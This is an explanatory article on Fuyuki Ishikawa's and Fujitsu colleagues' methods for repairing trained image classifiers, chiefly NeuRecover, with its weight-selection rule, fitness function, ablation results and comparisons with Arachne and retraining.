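# Fuyuki Ishikawa's work on repairing deep neural networks, including NeuRecover

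## Why repair a trained neural network instead of retraining it?

Repairing a deep neural network (DNN) means changing a trained network to correct specified mistakes while keeping its correct behaviour. A DNN is a many-layered model whose behaviour depends on numbers learned from data, often millions of them. A repair method changes a few of those numbers directly, whereas retraining, the usual alternative, runs the learning process again with added data and can change them all. Fuyuki Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo, has co-authored several repair methods. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto et al., 2022) presents the best known of these. Shogo Tokui of Fujitsu led that work, and Ishikawa was the only author from outside the company.

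### What retraining disturbs

Most experiments on DNN repair use image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. Their units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals from the previous layer by weights, the learned numbers on the connections, and adds up the products and a bias, another learned number. A layer with input $x$ thus computes $o = wx + b$ and passes on $A(o)$, where $A$ is a fixed non-linear function. The last layer has one unit per label, and the network returns the label whose unit has the largest output.

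Training sets the weights. A loss function $L$ measures how far the output lies from the correct label. For every weight, the training procedure computes the gradient $\partial L/\partial w$, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and then takes a small step that lowers the loss:

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. One pass through the training data is an epoch, and training normally takes many.

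Suppose the classifier in a driving system too often mistakes pedestrians for something else. Engineers would normally collect more pictures of pedestrians and retrain it. The National Institute of Informatics' press release *Techniques for Effectively and Efficiently Mitigating Risks by Misperception of Image Recognition* (2023), which gives this example, says that retraining "shuffles" millions of values and that engineers need a good deal of trial and error to get the fix they wanted. The weights that affect the answer for a pedestrian also affect the answers for buses and road signs, and ordinary training does not protect each answer that was already correct. It lowers the loss over the data as a whole, so a step that worsens the answers for a few pictures can still lower the loss if it improves enough others.

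A regression, or broken input, is an input that the network handled correctly before an update and wrongly after it. Retraining is still better for raising overall performance when time and data are plentiful. *RepTran* (2026), a paper on repairing Transformer networks, treats repair and retraining as complementary, with repair reserved for controlled changes when time and data are short.

### Counting repairs and regressions

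Two percentages describe the outcome of a repair. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong inputs that are right afterwards. The break rate is the share of previously correct inputs that are wrong afterwards:

$$\text{repair rate} = \frac{\text{inputs fixed}}{\text{inputs wrong before}} \times 100 \qquad \text{break rate} = \frac{\text{inputs broken}}{\text{inputs right before}} \times 100$$

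Some experiments calculate the repair rate as a share of all the inputs the network got wrong, and others as a share of only those the repair targeted, so a repair rate is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were counted.

The two rates are also percentages of very different totals. If a classifier gets 9,000 inputs right and 1,000 wrong, breaking 1% of the correct inputs loses 90 correct answers, while repairing 1% of the wrong ones gains 10. The repair rate must be nine times the break rate just to keep accuracy unchanged, and this ratio rises with the accuracy of the original network. One of the traffic-sign classifiers that Tokui and colleagues set out to repair had on average 12,156 correct and 474 wrong test inputs, so one percentage point of break rate cancels the gain from almost 26 points of repair rate.

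An update that fixes more inputs than it breaks may still not be good enough in safety work. If it fixes 100 inputs and breaks 60, accuracy goes up, but engineers face 60 new failures that nobody has assessed. Tokui and colleagues point out that in safety-critical applications, people have to examine failed cases and explain why the risk is acceptable, so each regression means repeating part of that costly work. Safety standards for automated driving also call for engineers to consider how severe a hazard each type of error leads to and in what situations. In a 2023 presentation, *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術*, Ishikawa said that an average figure such as "85% or more correct" does not by itself secure safety or trust.

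### The Engineerable AI project

Much of Ishikawa's repair research took place within the Engineerable AI (eAI) project, which he led from January 2021 to March 2025 with funding from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). One branch of the project built medical diagnosis networks from scarce data. In the other, which dealt with automated driving, teams at NII, Fujitsu and Kyushu University worked on repair. The NII team looked for the weights responsible for particular types of misperception and for ways to combine the fixes according to risk. Fujitsu and NII developed the methods for suppressing regressions. The Kyushu team, under Ma Lei and Zhao Jianjun, tried other approaches, including changing the network's structure.

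In the March 2023 release from the National Institute of Informatics, Ishikawa explained why he chose the problem. Repair begins after a team has an AI system that works reasonably well. He said that debugging, including avoiding regressions, had been "a most error-prone and costly task" in traditional software. He considered similar difficulties unavoidable in safety-critical AI, where engineers must analyse risks in fine detail.

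His later talks call this aim "AI performance alignment", a phrase that appears in the titles of both *DNN Repair Techniques for AI Performance Alignment for Safety Requirements* (2024) and *AI性能調整ツールと交通領域への適用 / AI Performance Alignment* (2025). The Japanese term in the second title, 性能調整, means "performance adjustment". Here, "alignment" means bringing a network's various error rates into line with a set of safety requirements, not aligning an AI system with human values. JST's final project report, *終了報告書（本格研究）*, also uses the word in this narrower sense, for adjusting a driving network against 16 indicators of different misclassifications.

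### Arachne, the starting point

NeuRecover builds on Arachne, a method from South Korea that Sohn, Kang and Yoo introduced in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Arachne adapts a procedure from automated program repair, which finds the suspicious part of a program, generates candidate patches, and tests them. In a network, the suspicious part is a set of weights, and a patch is a set of new values for them. Finding the weights is called fault localisation, and the whole procedure is called search-based repair. Sohn, Kang and Yoo offered Arachne as a stopgap until engineers could retrain the network properly.

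The 2019 version of Arachne starts localisation from the connections into the last layer. The classifier that the authors trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, had 40,960 of these connections. Arachne gives each weight a score for backward impact, which is the gradient $\partial L/\partial w$ computed on the wrong inputs, and keeps only the highest-scoring weights, twenty for every wrong input. It then gives these weights a second score for forward impact, which is the output $o_i$ of the unit where the connection begins, multiplied by the weight $w_{i,j}$. That product is the connection's contribution to the signal arriving at the label's unit.

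The scores stay separate because a connection can carry a strong signal without being to blame for the mistake. *FairFLRep* (2025), a later paper that adapts the approach to unfair classifiers, explains that a high gradient suggests responsibility for the error, and a high forward impact suggests influence over the decision. Arachne combines the scores by taking the Pareto front, the set of weights that no other weight beats on both scores. Suppose weight A scores 0.9 for gradient and 0.2 for forward impact, B scores 0.5 and 0.6, and C scores 0.4 and 0.5. C drops out because B beats it on both scores, while A and B stay because neither beats the other on both. When Arachne was given five inputs that the network got wrong, the front contained about five weights on average.

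This choice of weights matters. In 30 attempts to fix a single misclassified picture, Sohn and colleagues succeeded 11 times on CIFAR-10 and 19 times on a set of German traffic signs. Choosing weights by gradient alone gave 7 and 10 successes, and choosing them at random gave none. The advantage over gradient alone is modest for so few runs, but the complete failure of random choice is hard to attribute to chance.

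The second phase searches for better values. Ishikawa, in his research statement *研究紹介* (2024), describes the general idea of such methods: define a score for what counts as good, then let the computer try things out on the spot to raise it, without learning from a large store of past data. The 2019 Arachne used particle swarm optimisation. Each of 100 "particles" is a list $\vec{x}$ of candidate values for the chosen weights. The particles start at random positions drawn from the spread of existing weights in the layer, and at each round every particle moves:

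$$\vec{v}_{\text{new}} = \chi\left[\vec{v} + r_1(\vec{b} - \vec{x}) + r_2(\vec{g} - \vec{x})\right], \qquad \vec{x}_{\text{new}} = \vec{x} + \vec{v}_{\text{new}}$$

The velocity $\vec{v}$ keeps part of its previous direction but is also pulled towards $\vec{b}$, the best position this particle has found so far, and $\vec{g}$, the best that any particle has found. The strength of each pull varies from round to round because the multipliers $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random numbers between zero and a fixed limit, 4.1 in the experiments. The factor $\chi$, about 0.73 with these settings, damps the movement so that the swarm settles. The search runs for at most 100 rounds and stops early after ten without improvement.

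"Best" here means the highest value of a fitness function, which for Arachne was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{f + 1}{L_{\text{wrong}} + 1} + \frac{k + 1}{L_{\text{right}} + 1}$$

Here $f$ is the number of targeted wrong inputs that a candidate fixes, and $k$ is the number of correct inputs, out of a random sample, that it keeps correct. $L_{\text{wrong}}$ and $L_{\text{right}}$ are the network's losses on those two groups. Because the losses are in the denominators, a candidate scores higher for moving an input closer to the right answer, even before the label flips. The formula uses raw counts, so the balance between fixing and preserving depends on the sample sizes. With five wrong inputs and 200 correct ones, as in several of the experiments, the first fraction can never exceed 6, while the second can reach 201.

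The authors compared Arachne with further training on the same five wrong and 200 correct pictures. Such training is a much weaker remedy than retraining on a full dataset. For the second most common confusion on CIFAR-10, the extra training fixed 75% of the targeted inputs and Arachne fixed 44%. But only 20% of the training runs fixed at least one input without breaking any of the 200 correct pictures, compared with 80% of Arachne's runs. Checking only 200 pictures can easily miss damage elsewhere. When the authors targeted cats misclassified as dogs, that error fell by 27.5% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data, but the network began to label as cats some dogs it had previously recognised. Average test accuracy rose only slightly, from 69.99% to 70.07%.

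Tokui and colleagues traced such damage to the localisation step. Arachne computed both scores using only inputs that the network got wrong. It considered inputs that the network got right later, in the fitness function, after it had chosen the weights. If a chosen weight also matters for those inputs, the search can limit the harm but cannot pick a different weight.

The criticism fits the 2019 preprint of *Arachne* but not the later peer-reviewed journal version. In a revised text of Sohn, Kang and Yoo's *Arachne*, localisation divides each weight's score on inputs the network gets wrong by one plus its score on an equal number of inputs it gets right, which favours weights that matter mostly for the mistakes. The revision also replaces particle swarm optimisation with differential evolution, which builds a new candidate by adding to an existing one a scaled difference between two others,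 $v = x_1 + F(x_2 - x_3)$, usually for only some of the weights. The new candidate replaces an old one only if its fitness is at least as high.

The trade-off remained even when localisation took correct inputs into account. The revised fitness function has a setting that multiplies the credit for fixing wrong inputs. At its default of ten, a repair of the cat-to-dog error raised accuracy on cats by 40 percentage points and lowered accuracy on dogs by 37, on pictures that the repair had not used. At a setting of one, the changes shrank to 5.7 and 3.8 points. Part of the damage therefore came from giving fixes so much weight, but even at the lower setting, accuracy on dogs fell by roughly two points for every three gained on cats. NeuRecover, which started from the 2019 version, instead uses the network's training history to judge which weights are safe to change.

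## How does NeuRecover decide which weights to change?

NeuRecover compares the trained network with a copy saved slightly earlier in training. The trained network gets some inputs wrong that the earlier copy got right, and others right that the earlier copy got wrong. Both kinds of change give clues about what individual weights do. Tokui and colleagues took the idea from debugging ordinary software, where engineers use a program's editing history to locate faults. If a program worked before last week's edits and fails after them, the edited lines are the obvious place to look.

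NeuRecover is based on two assumptions. A mistake should be relatively easy to correct if the network classified the same input correctly at some point during training, and a repair should cause fewer regressions if it doesn't change the weights that support correct answers.

### Sorting the inputs

Let $M_n$ be the network after $n$ epochs and $M_{n-k}$ the copy saved $k$ epochs earlier. NeuRecover runs both copies on the repair set, which consists of labelled pictures kept out of training. In the experiments $k$ was 1, so the comparison covered only the last two epochs. The regressed data are the inputs that $M_{n-k}$ got right and $M_n$ gets wrong, and the improved data are those that went from wrong to right. Both terms refer to changes during the original training, not to changes caused by the repair.

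These two groups are small. Tokui and colleagues tested nine networks. Of the test inputs that each network got wrong after the tenth epoch, it had got between 7% and 41% right after the ninth. The ninth-epoch copy also got the rest wrong, so the assumption about once-correct inputs gives little help with them unless a still earlier epoch got them right.

The improved data made up only 1% to 12% of each network's correct answers. NeuRecover therefore protects the weights that matter for recently learned answers. At this stage, it does not protect a weight that matters only for pictures the network has classified correctly since the third epoch. It considers those pictures only later, when the search checks candidate values for damage. Tokui and colleagues had criticised Arachne for the same arrangement.

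### Choosing the weights

NeuRecover next calculates five quantities for each weight:

- its change between the two copies, $w_{\text{diff}} = w_n - w_{n-k}$;
- its backward and forward impact on the regressed data;
- its backward and forward impact on the improved data.

NeuRecover scores weights by backward and forward impact, as Arachne does. It also uses how much each weight changed during training, because it assumes that the weights that moved most caused the network's answers to change.

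NeuRecover then ranks the weights by each quantity and keeps the top $N_g$ from each ranking. This gives five sets: $W_{\text{diff}}$ for change, $B_{\text{reg}}$ and $F_{\text{reg}}$ for backward and forward impact on the regressed data, and $B_{\text{imp}}$ and $F_{\text{imp}}$ for the improved data. The weights to repair are

$$W = (W_{\text{diff}} \cap B_{\text{reg}} \cap F_{\text{reg}}) \setminus (B_{\text{imp}} \cap F_{\text{imp}})$$

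NeuRecover selects weights that have a high backward and forward impact on the regressed data and changed a lot in the last epoch. It excludes any that also have a high backward and forward impact on the improved data.

An invented example with eight weights and $N_g = 4$ shows the steps. Suppose the rankings give

- $B_{\text{reg}} = \{1,2,3,4\}$ and $F_{\text{reg}} = \{1,2,3,5\}$
- $W_{\text{diff}} = \{1,2,6,7\}$
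- $B_{\text{imp}} = \{2,5,6,8\}$ and $F_{\text{imp}} = \{2,4,7,8\}$

Weights 1, 2 and 3 are in both sets for the regressed data. Weight 3 drops out because it barely changed. Weights 2 and 8 are in both sets for the improved data, so weight 2 drops out as well, and only weight 1 remains.

This rule is stricter than Arachne's Pareto front, which can keep a weight that scores very high on one measure and low on the other. The rule can also leave no weights to repair. You, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested 16 repair methods in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*. NeuRecover failed on one of their five datasets, a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and greyscale pictures, because the two saved versions of the network differed too little to show which units were at fault.

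The networks in the original experiments were unlikely to have this problem. They were trained for only ten epochs, which Tokui and colleagues acknowledge was not enough, and their answers were still changing. In the last epoch, the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network went from right to wrong on 734 of the 10,000 test pictures and from wrong to right on 907. A network normally changes less between epochs as its training settles. Engineers could then raise $k$ to compare copies further apart, but the experiments did not try other values.

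The need for saved copies also limits where engineers can use the method. You and colleagues could not run NeuRecover on a ready-made ImageNet classifier because they had no earlier versions of it. None of the other 15 methods needed them. Fujitsu engineers had the same problem in a trial on car images because nobody had recorded the training history. Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) therefore used a simplified version that did not need this history in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*.

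### Searching for new values

NeuRecover uses particle swarm optimisation to find new values for the chosen weights, as Arachne did, but with three changes to the procedure.

NeuRecover considers every fully connected layer, not just the last layer. In a fully connected layer, each unit receives signals from all the units in the previous layer. The test networks had two or three of these layers after 6 to 16 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in the image. NeuRecover leaves the convolutional layers unchanged.

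Both methods guard against damage by using inputs that the network already classifies correctly. Arachne draws these at random, whereas NeuRecover takes the ones with the largest error, measured as the mean squared difference between the network's output and the correct output. These inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where a small weight change can alter the predicted label. Tokui and colleagues reasoned that if the borderline cases stay correct, the easier ones should too.

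The remaining change is to the fitness function, which now uses proportions instead of raw counts:

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{f/N_{\text{wrong}} + 1}{L_{\text{wrong}} + 1} + \alpha \cdot \frac{c/N_{\text{right}} + 1}{L_{\text{right}} + 1}$$

Here a candidate fixes $f$ of the $N_{\text{wrong}}$ wrong inputs and keeps $c$ of the $N_{\text{right}}$ sampled correct inputs correct. As before, $L_{\text{wrong}}$ and $L_{\text{right}}$ are the losses on the two groups. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much preserving correct answers counts. It was 1 in the general experiments and 5 in those that targeted one type of mistake. In the revised Arachne and in *RepTran*, $\alpha$ instead multiplies the credit for fixing mistakes, so a higher value there favours fixing mistakes over preserving correct answers.

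Suppose the search uses 1,000 inputs that the network gets wrong and 200 that it gets right. Under Arachne's formula, fixing a tenth of the first group adds 100 to the first numerator, while breaking a tenth of the second group subtracts 20 from the second. Ignoring the losses, the score can therefore rise even when a change breaks many inputs that the network got right. If the numerators are proportions instead of counts, each changes by 0.1, whatever the sample sizes.

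Even at $\alpha = 1$, the search can prefer a candidate that makes the network less accurate. Leaving the losses aside again, one percentage point of repair rate offsets one point of break rate, but the point of break rate normally represents far more inputs because correct answers far outnumber mistakes. Using borderline inputs partly compensates, because they break more easily than typical ones and so exaggerate the damage.

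### Which ingredient does the work?

Tokui and colleagues tested NeuRecover's design by changing one component at a time. They used an eight-layer network and two larger standard networks, VGG16 and VGG19, on each of three datasets: German traffic signs, CIFAR-10, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They split the original training data into five parts, used four for training and one for repair, and averaged the results over four such splits. Before repair, the networks' test accuracy ranged from 54% to 96%.

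One altered version ignored how much each weight had changed, and another ignored the improved data. A third replaced NeuRecover's fitness function with Arachne's. The table gives the percentage of previously correct test inputs that each version broke, with simple averages of the nine results at the bottom.

| Dataset and network | Full method | Without weight change | Without improved data | With Arachne's fitness function |
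|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8-layer | 1.68 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 1.71 | 3.98 | 2.73 | 1.73 |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | 9.16 | 10.86 | 15.72 | 21.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer | 4.98 | 1.75 | 2.07 | 19.93 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.08 | 2.98 | 6.07 | 18.72 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 8.78 | 7.53 | 12.57 | 34.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8-layer | 0.68 | 1.93 | 1.35 | 9.08 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 1.31 | 2.75 | 2.17 | 14.20 |
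| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 1.54 | 4.10 | 5.28 | 20.12 |
| **Average break rate** | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| **Average repair rate** | 11.1 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 23.6 |

The fitness function made by far the largest difference, as Tokui and colleagues say. The full method had a lower break rate than the version with Arachne's function in eight of the nine settings. The rates were effectively equal in one of the eight, VGG16 on traffic signs, but most of the other gaps were very large. For VGG19 on Fashion-MNIST, the version with Arachne's function broke about 1,690 correct answers and fixed 490 wrong ones, while the full method broke about 130 and fixed 120.

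The sizes of the two input groups may explain much of this. With raw counts, fixing mistakes has more influence when a network makes more of them. The break rate with Arachne's function was lowest, at 0.3%, for the most accurate network, and highest, at 34.7%, for a network that got 42% of its test inputs wrong. Less accurate networks may also be easier to damage for other reasons, since the full method did worse on them too.

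The evidence for using training history is weaker. The full method had a lower break rate than the version that ignored weight change in only five of nine settings, and the averages were almost the same. On CIFAR-10, all three networks lost fewer correct answers when NeuRecover ignored weight change. The evidence for excluding weights that matter for the improved data is stronger. The full method broke fewer inputs than the version without this exclusion in seven of nine settings, and the average difference was larger.

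However, in all seven settings where excluding those weights lowered the break rate, it also lowered the repair rate. In the other two settings, both rates rose. This suggests that the exclusion mostly changes how strongly the repair alters the network, and does less to separate helpful changes from harmful ones.

Dividing the average break rate by the average repair rate gives a rough measure of the damage per repair. This ratio is 0.34 for the full method, 0.30 without weight change, 0.39 without the improved data and 0.66 with Arachne's fitness function. By this measure, considering weight change did not help, and considering the improved data helped a little. Arachne itself has a ratio of 0.91 on the same nine networks, so something in NeuRecover besides the fitness function seems to help. That could be the extra layers or the borderline inputs rather than the history. Tokui and colleagues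 report that those two changes contributed to some extent, but they left out the figures for lack of space.

On the most accurate network, an eight-layer traffic-sign classifier, the full method did worse overall than the version that ignored the improved data. The full method broke about 204 correct answers and fixed 64 wrong ones, while the other version broke 51 and fixed 56. This case matters more than its share of the table suggests, because engineers are more likely to repair a network that already works well than one that is right only half the time.

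The differences may also come from the number of weights changed. For the same $N_g$, removing either history condition can lengthen the list of weights to change but never shorten it. In the invented example, ignoring weight change leaves weights 1 and 3, and ignoring the improved data leaves 1 and 2. In *RepTran*'s experiments, changing more weights usually raised both the repair rate and the break rate. NeuRecover's lower break rates could therefore come partly from changing fewer weights rather than choosing better ones, although this cannot explain the settings where the full method broke more. Tokui and colleagues did not include a version that removed the same number of weights at random, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

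## Does NeuRecover fix mistakes without causing new ones?

NeuRecover does cause new mistakes, though often fewer than Arachne or retraining. In the main experiment by Tokui and colleagues, it made networks fail on 0.08% to 9.2% of the test inputs they had previously got right, and accuracy fell in 11 of 18 settings. The experiment used the same three datasets and three network designs as their tests of NeuRecover's components, but they stopped training after five or ten epochs.

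### Comparison with Arachne

Tokui and colleagues write in their abstract that NeuRecover often caused less than a quarter as many regressions as Arachne, and in some cases less than a tenth. Their detailed results support this, with NeuRecover's break rate below a quarter of Arachne's in nine of the 18 settings and below a tenth in three. But in two of those three, NeuRecover barely changed the network. On the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network after five epochs, it fixed about six of the 10,000 test pictures and broke about six others.

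Arachne had the lower break rate in six of the 18 settings. But in every setting, the method that fixed more inputs also broke more, so the break rate alone can't show which one does less damage for what it fixes. Accuracy is a fairer measure because it reflects both fixes and regressions. NeuRecover left the network more accurate than Arachne did in 16 settings. Arachne lowered the network's accuracy in 17, once by 14 percentage points.

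NeuRecover's advantage over Arachne was mostly on networks that were less accurate before repair. NeuRecover caused fewer new mistakes in nine of the ten settings where the original accuracy was below 85%, but Arachne caused fewer in five of the eight where it was above 85%.

### Comparison with retraining

For retraining, Tokui and colleagues trained the network again from its initial state for the same number of epochs. They used the original training data plus the repair-set pictures the network had got wrong and a sample of those it had got right. They give figures only for the ten-epoch networks, but report that the five-epoch results were very similar. The table compares the three methods, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

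| Dataset and network | Break rate (%): NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining | Accuracy change: NeuRecover | Arachne | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 8-layer | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +0.7 |
| Traffic signs, VGG16 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Traffic signs, VGG19 | 9.2 | 27.1 | 7.1 | −1.0 | −8.5 | +1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer | 5.0 | 13.9 | 11.1 | −2.1 | −7.1 | +1.5 |
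| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 5.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 8.8 | 38.2 | 6.5 | −1.4 | −14.3 | +2.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8-layer | 0.7 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG19 | 1.5 | 20.5 | 2.2 | −0.1 | −13.0 | +1.3 |

Retraining raised accuracy in all nine settings, while NeuRecover raised it in two. NeuRecover caused fewer new mistakes than retraining in six settings, but in four of those the gap was about one percentage point or less.

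On the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, NeuRecover fixed about 152 of the 2,542 test pictures the network had misclassified, but caused new errors on about 371 of the 7,458 it had classified correctly. Retraining fixed about 970 and caused about 825 new errors. A team that has to examine every new error would have less than half as many to examine after NeuRecover, but the network would make about 2,760 errors in total, compared with about 2,400 after retraining.

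Retraining did better than NeuRecover on the most accurate network, the eight-layer traffic-sign classifier. It fixed about 217 inputs and broke 130, while NeuRecover fixed 64 and broke 204. Tokui and colleagues conclude that retraining is the better choice when any improvement is welcome and some regressions are acceptable. They suggest that it does well in this kind of test because it can fix whichever mistakes are easiest.

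### Repairing one type of mistake

Tokui and colleagues expected NeuRecover to do better when engineers need to correct one particular type of mistake. They therefore targeted two common mistakes, cats classified as dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts classified as T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST. They left out the traffic-sign dataset, which has so many labels that each type of mistake has few examples.

NeuRecover's break rate ranged from 0.2% to 2.0%. It was less than a quarter of retraining's in all six cases and about a tenth or less in three of them. The highest figure, 2.035%, is slightly above the 2% limit given in the abstract. However, NeuRecover fixed only 2% to 12% of the cat or shirt images that the network had misclassified, while retraining fixed 9% to 36% and Arachne 9% to 70%.

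The next table converts these rates into approximate numbers of test pictures. "Fixed" counts only cats or shirts, while "broken" counts pictures of every class.

| Target and network | NeuRecover: fixed / broken | Arachne: fixed / broken | Retraining: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 8-layer | 56 / 131 | 169 / 483 | 161 / 945 |
| Cats, VGG16 | 16 / 40 | 113 / 301 | 59 / 400 |
| Cats, VGG19 | 36 / 117 | 298 / 1,369 | 57 / 493 |
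| Shirts, 8-layer | 24 / 49 | 56 / 262 | 66 / 284 |
| Shirts, VGG16 | 5 / 25 | 23 / 67 | 37 / 256 |
| Shirts, VGG19 | 8 / 17 | 292 / 1,319 | 38 / 192 |

A low break rate is weak evidence on its own, since a tool that changed nothing would have a break rate of zero. The number of pictures broken per targeted fix is more informative. NeuRecover broke between about two and five, while retraining broke between four and nine. NeuRecover's figure was lower than retraining's in all six cases and lower than Arachne's in five. This is the paper's best evidence that NeuRecover repairs selectively, although part of the difference could arise because a small update makes the easiest fixes first.

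The counts leave out fixes to other classes, and there could be many. When NeuRecover targeted cats on VGG16, it fixed 16 cats and broke 40 pictures, but the model still classified about 33 more pictures correctly overall. NeuRecover must therefore have fixed nearly 60 pictures that it had not targeted.

The methods also caused new errors in different classes. Arachne corrected many cats but broke many dogs, the class being confused with cats. Retraining broke pictures across many classes, and it often fixed and broke large numbers within the same class, such as coats in Fashion-MNIST. Tokui and colleagues call this a "shuffling effect". They consider it a serious problem for safety work because the total accuracy can stay the same while different inputs fail.

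Ishikawa and his colleagues describe NeuRecover as conservative and accept that it fixes relatively few mistakes. Accuracy stayed flat or fell in many of the tests, which they take to show that repair involves unavoidable trade-offs. They think engineers should therefore weigh the consequences of particular mistakes as well as overall accuracy. A few acceptable fixes may then be more useful than many fixes that force a team to repeat its risk analysis.

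The authors discussed this reasoning at an informal workshop with practitioners from more than ten companies. All of them agreed that repairs aimed at particular mistakes were important. Some wanted to correct the worst-performing type of failure. Others cared more about one label, such as a stop sign, or one direction of error, such as mistaking another sign for "go ahead". The discussion is evidence that targeted repair is needed, but not that fixing 2% to 12% of the targeted mistakes would satisfy these companies.

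### Limits of the comparison

Several limitations of the experiment make the size of NeuRecover's advantage uncertain. The networks were not fully trained, and some classified only about half the images correctly. The authors planned to average over five splits of the data but ran four, because of a bug in their code and a lack of time. All the tests involved image classification, and the tables give averages without showing how much individual runs varied.

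The comparison with Arachne also has problems. Sohn and colleagues had not released their code, so Tokui and colleagues reimplemented Arachne from the 2019 paper. Sohn and colleagues designed Arachne to correct a small set of mistakes, but in the general test it had to correct mistakes of every kind. In the targeted test, NeuRecover ran with $\alpha$ at 5, which favoured preserving correct answers. Arachne's fitness function had no such setting, so some of the gap may come from $\alpha$ rather than from the training history.

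You et al. independently tested NeuRecover on better-trained networks. They could run it on three of their five datasets (handwritten digits, faces and CIFAR-10), where the original networks had accuracies of 97.9%, 90.3% and 86.2%. NeuRecover lowered accuracy on all three and caused new errors on 1.38%, 0.96% and 1.37% of all test inputs, compared with 0.41%, 0.17% and 0.75% for Arachne.

On the digits, NeuRecover fixed mistakes on about 10 pictures and caused new ones on 69. On CIFAR-10, it fixed about 47 mistakes and caused 68, while Arachne fixed about 37 and caused about 37. NeuRecover also took nearly six and a half hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 minutes for Arachne.

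You and colleagues used the later version of Arachne by Sohn and colleagues, so their results do not contradict those from 2022. They fit the earlier pattern in which Arachne usually broke fewer inputs on accurate networks. The comparison is small, with only three datasets and three runs of each method, but it covers the kind of network a company is more likely to use.

The same study also compares changing selected weights with retraining or fine-tuning the whole network. Whole-network methods fixed 14.8% of mistakes on average, compared with 7.3% for methods that change selected weights. They broke only slightly more test inputs, 1.9% compared with 1.7%. These averages leave out five cases in which a whole-network method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, so they understate the risk of a large drop in accuracy.

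Across all 16 methods, You and colleagues found only 11 of 63 cases in which a method fixed more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of those involved whole-network methods. The researchers could reduce regressions by keeping the original network and combining its answers with those of the repaired one, for example by averaging the two networks' confidence in each label. This requires running both networks.

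### A trial at Fujitsu

Fujitsu engineers set a harder goal, a repair with no regressions. Nakagawa and colleagues presented the trial at a software engineering conference in 2023 and posted the paper online in 2025. Ishikawa was again the only author from outside the company. The network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes and had 27 convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. Fujitsu had collected the 10,186 pictures for security applications.

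The team's simplified tool, NeuRecoverLite, works without the training history. It selects weights with high backward and forward impact on inputs that the finished network gets wrong, and excludes those with the same high impact on inputs it gets right. This protects weights that matter for correct answers in general, whereas the full version protects only those that matter for recently learned ones. Because NeuRecoverLite doesn't use the training history, the trial provides no evidence about the value of that history.

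NeuRecoverLite starts half of its search particles at the network's existing weights, which makes regressions less likely. Its fitness function adds the share of mistakes fixed, $\alpha$ times the share of sampled correct inputs preserved, and a term for the loss. An optional rule sets the score to zero if a candidate gets any of those sampled inputs wrong.

The loss term in the printed formula is the new loss divided by the old one, so a candidate would score higher for increasing the loss. This is probably a misprint, since Nakagawa and colleagues write that the score rises as the loss falls.

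They define a repair's success at two levels. At the accuracy level, a repair succeeds if overall accuracy does not fall, even if the network gets some inputs wrong that it used to get right. At the instance level, the repair must not introduce any new mistakes on the group of inputs it targets. This stricter definition does not cover inputs outside that group, so a repair could meet it and still cause new mistakes there.

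The team ran three experiments:

- **Experiment A** targeted cars partly hidden behind other objects. The team avoided a fall in overall accuracy but could not avoid breaking individual inputs.
- **Experiment B** targeted pictures taken from the front or back. The team met both standards, with a small gain in accuracy.
- **Experiment C** had the same target as B, but the team made such pictures rare in training and more common at the repair stage, to imitate a change in conditions after deployment. It again met both standards, with an even smaller gain.

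Nakagawa and colleagues suggest that hidden cars were harder because the obstructions varied so much in size and position.

The team found these results by trying 66 combinations of settings by hand, running each ten times. Raising $\alpha$ reduced regressions but also reduced repairs. Doubling the sample of correct inputs from 500 to 1,000 unexpectedly increased regressions. The team explains that the fitness function uses proportions, so each broken input lowers the score by half as much when the sample is twice as large.

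When the team tried to prevent every instance-level regression on both the training and test data, few repairs remained, sometimes one or none. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged. Each input that must stay correct rules out some weight values, possibly including those that would fix a mistake. Under the optional all-or-nothing rule, a candidate that fixed many mistakes but broke one sampled input would score zero, so the search could easily keep the existing weights.

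The successful results also look better than an engineer could expect in advance, because the paper's charts show the cases with the fewest regressions on the test data. Nakagawa and colleagues had set aside validation data, but they do not describe using it to choose the settings. If they chose by test results, some of the 66 combinations may have looked free of regressions by luck. The trial shows that such repairs exist for some targets, but not that engineers could have identified them before seeing the test results. Nakagawa and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee a repair will cause no regressions on unseen data, but they see value in preventing them at least on known data.

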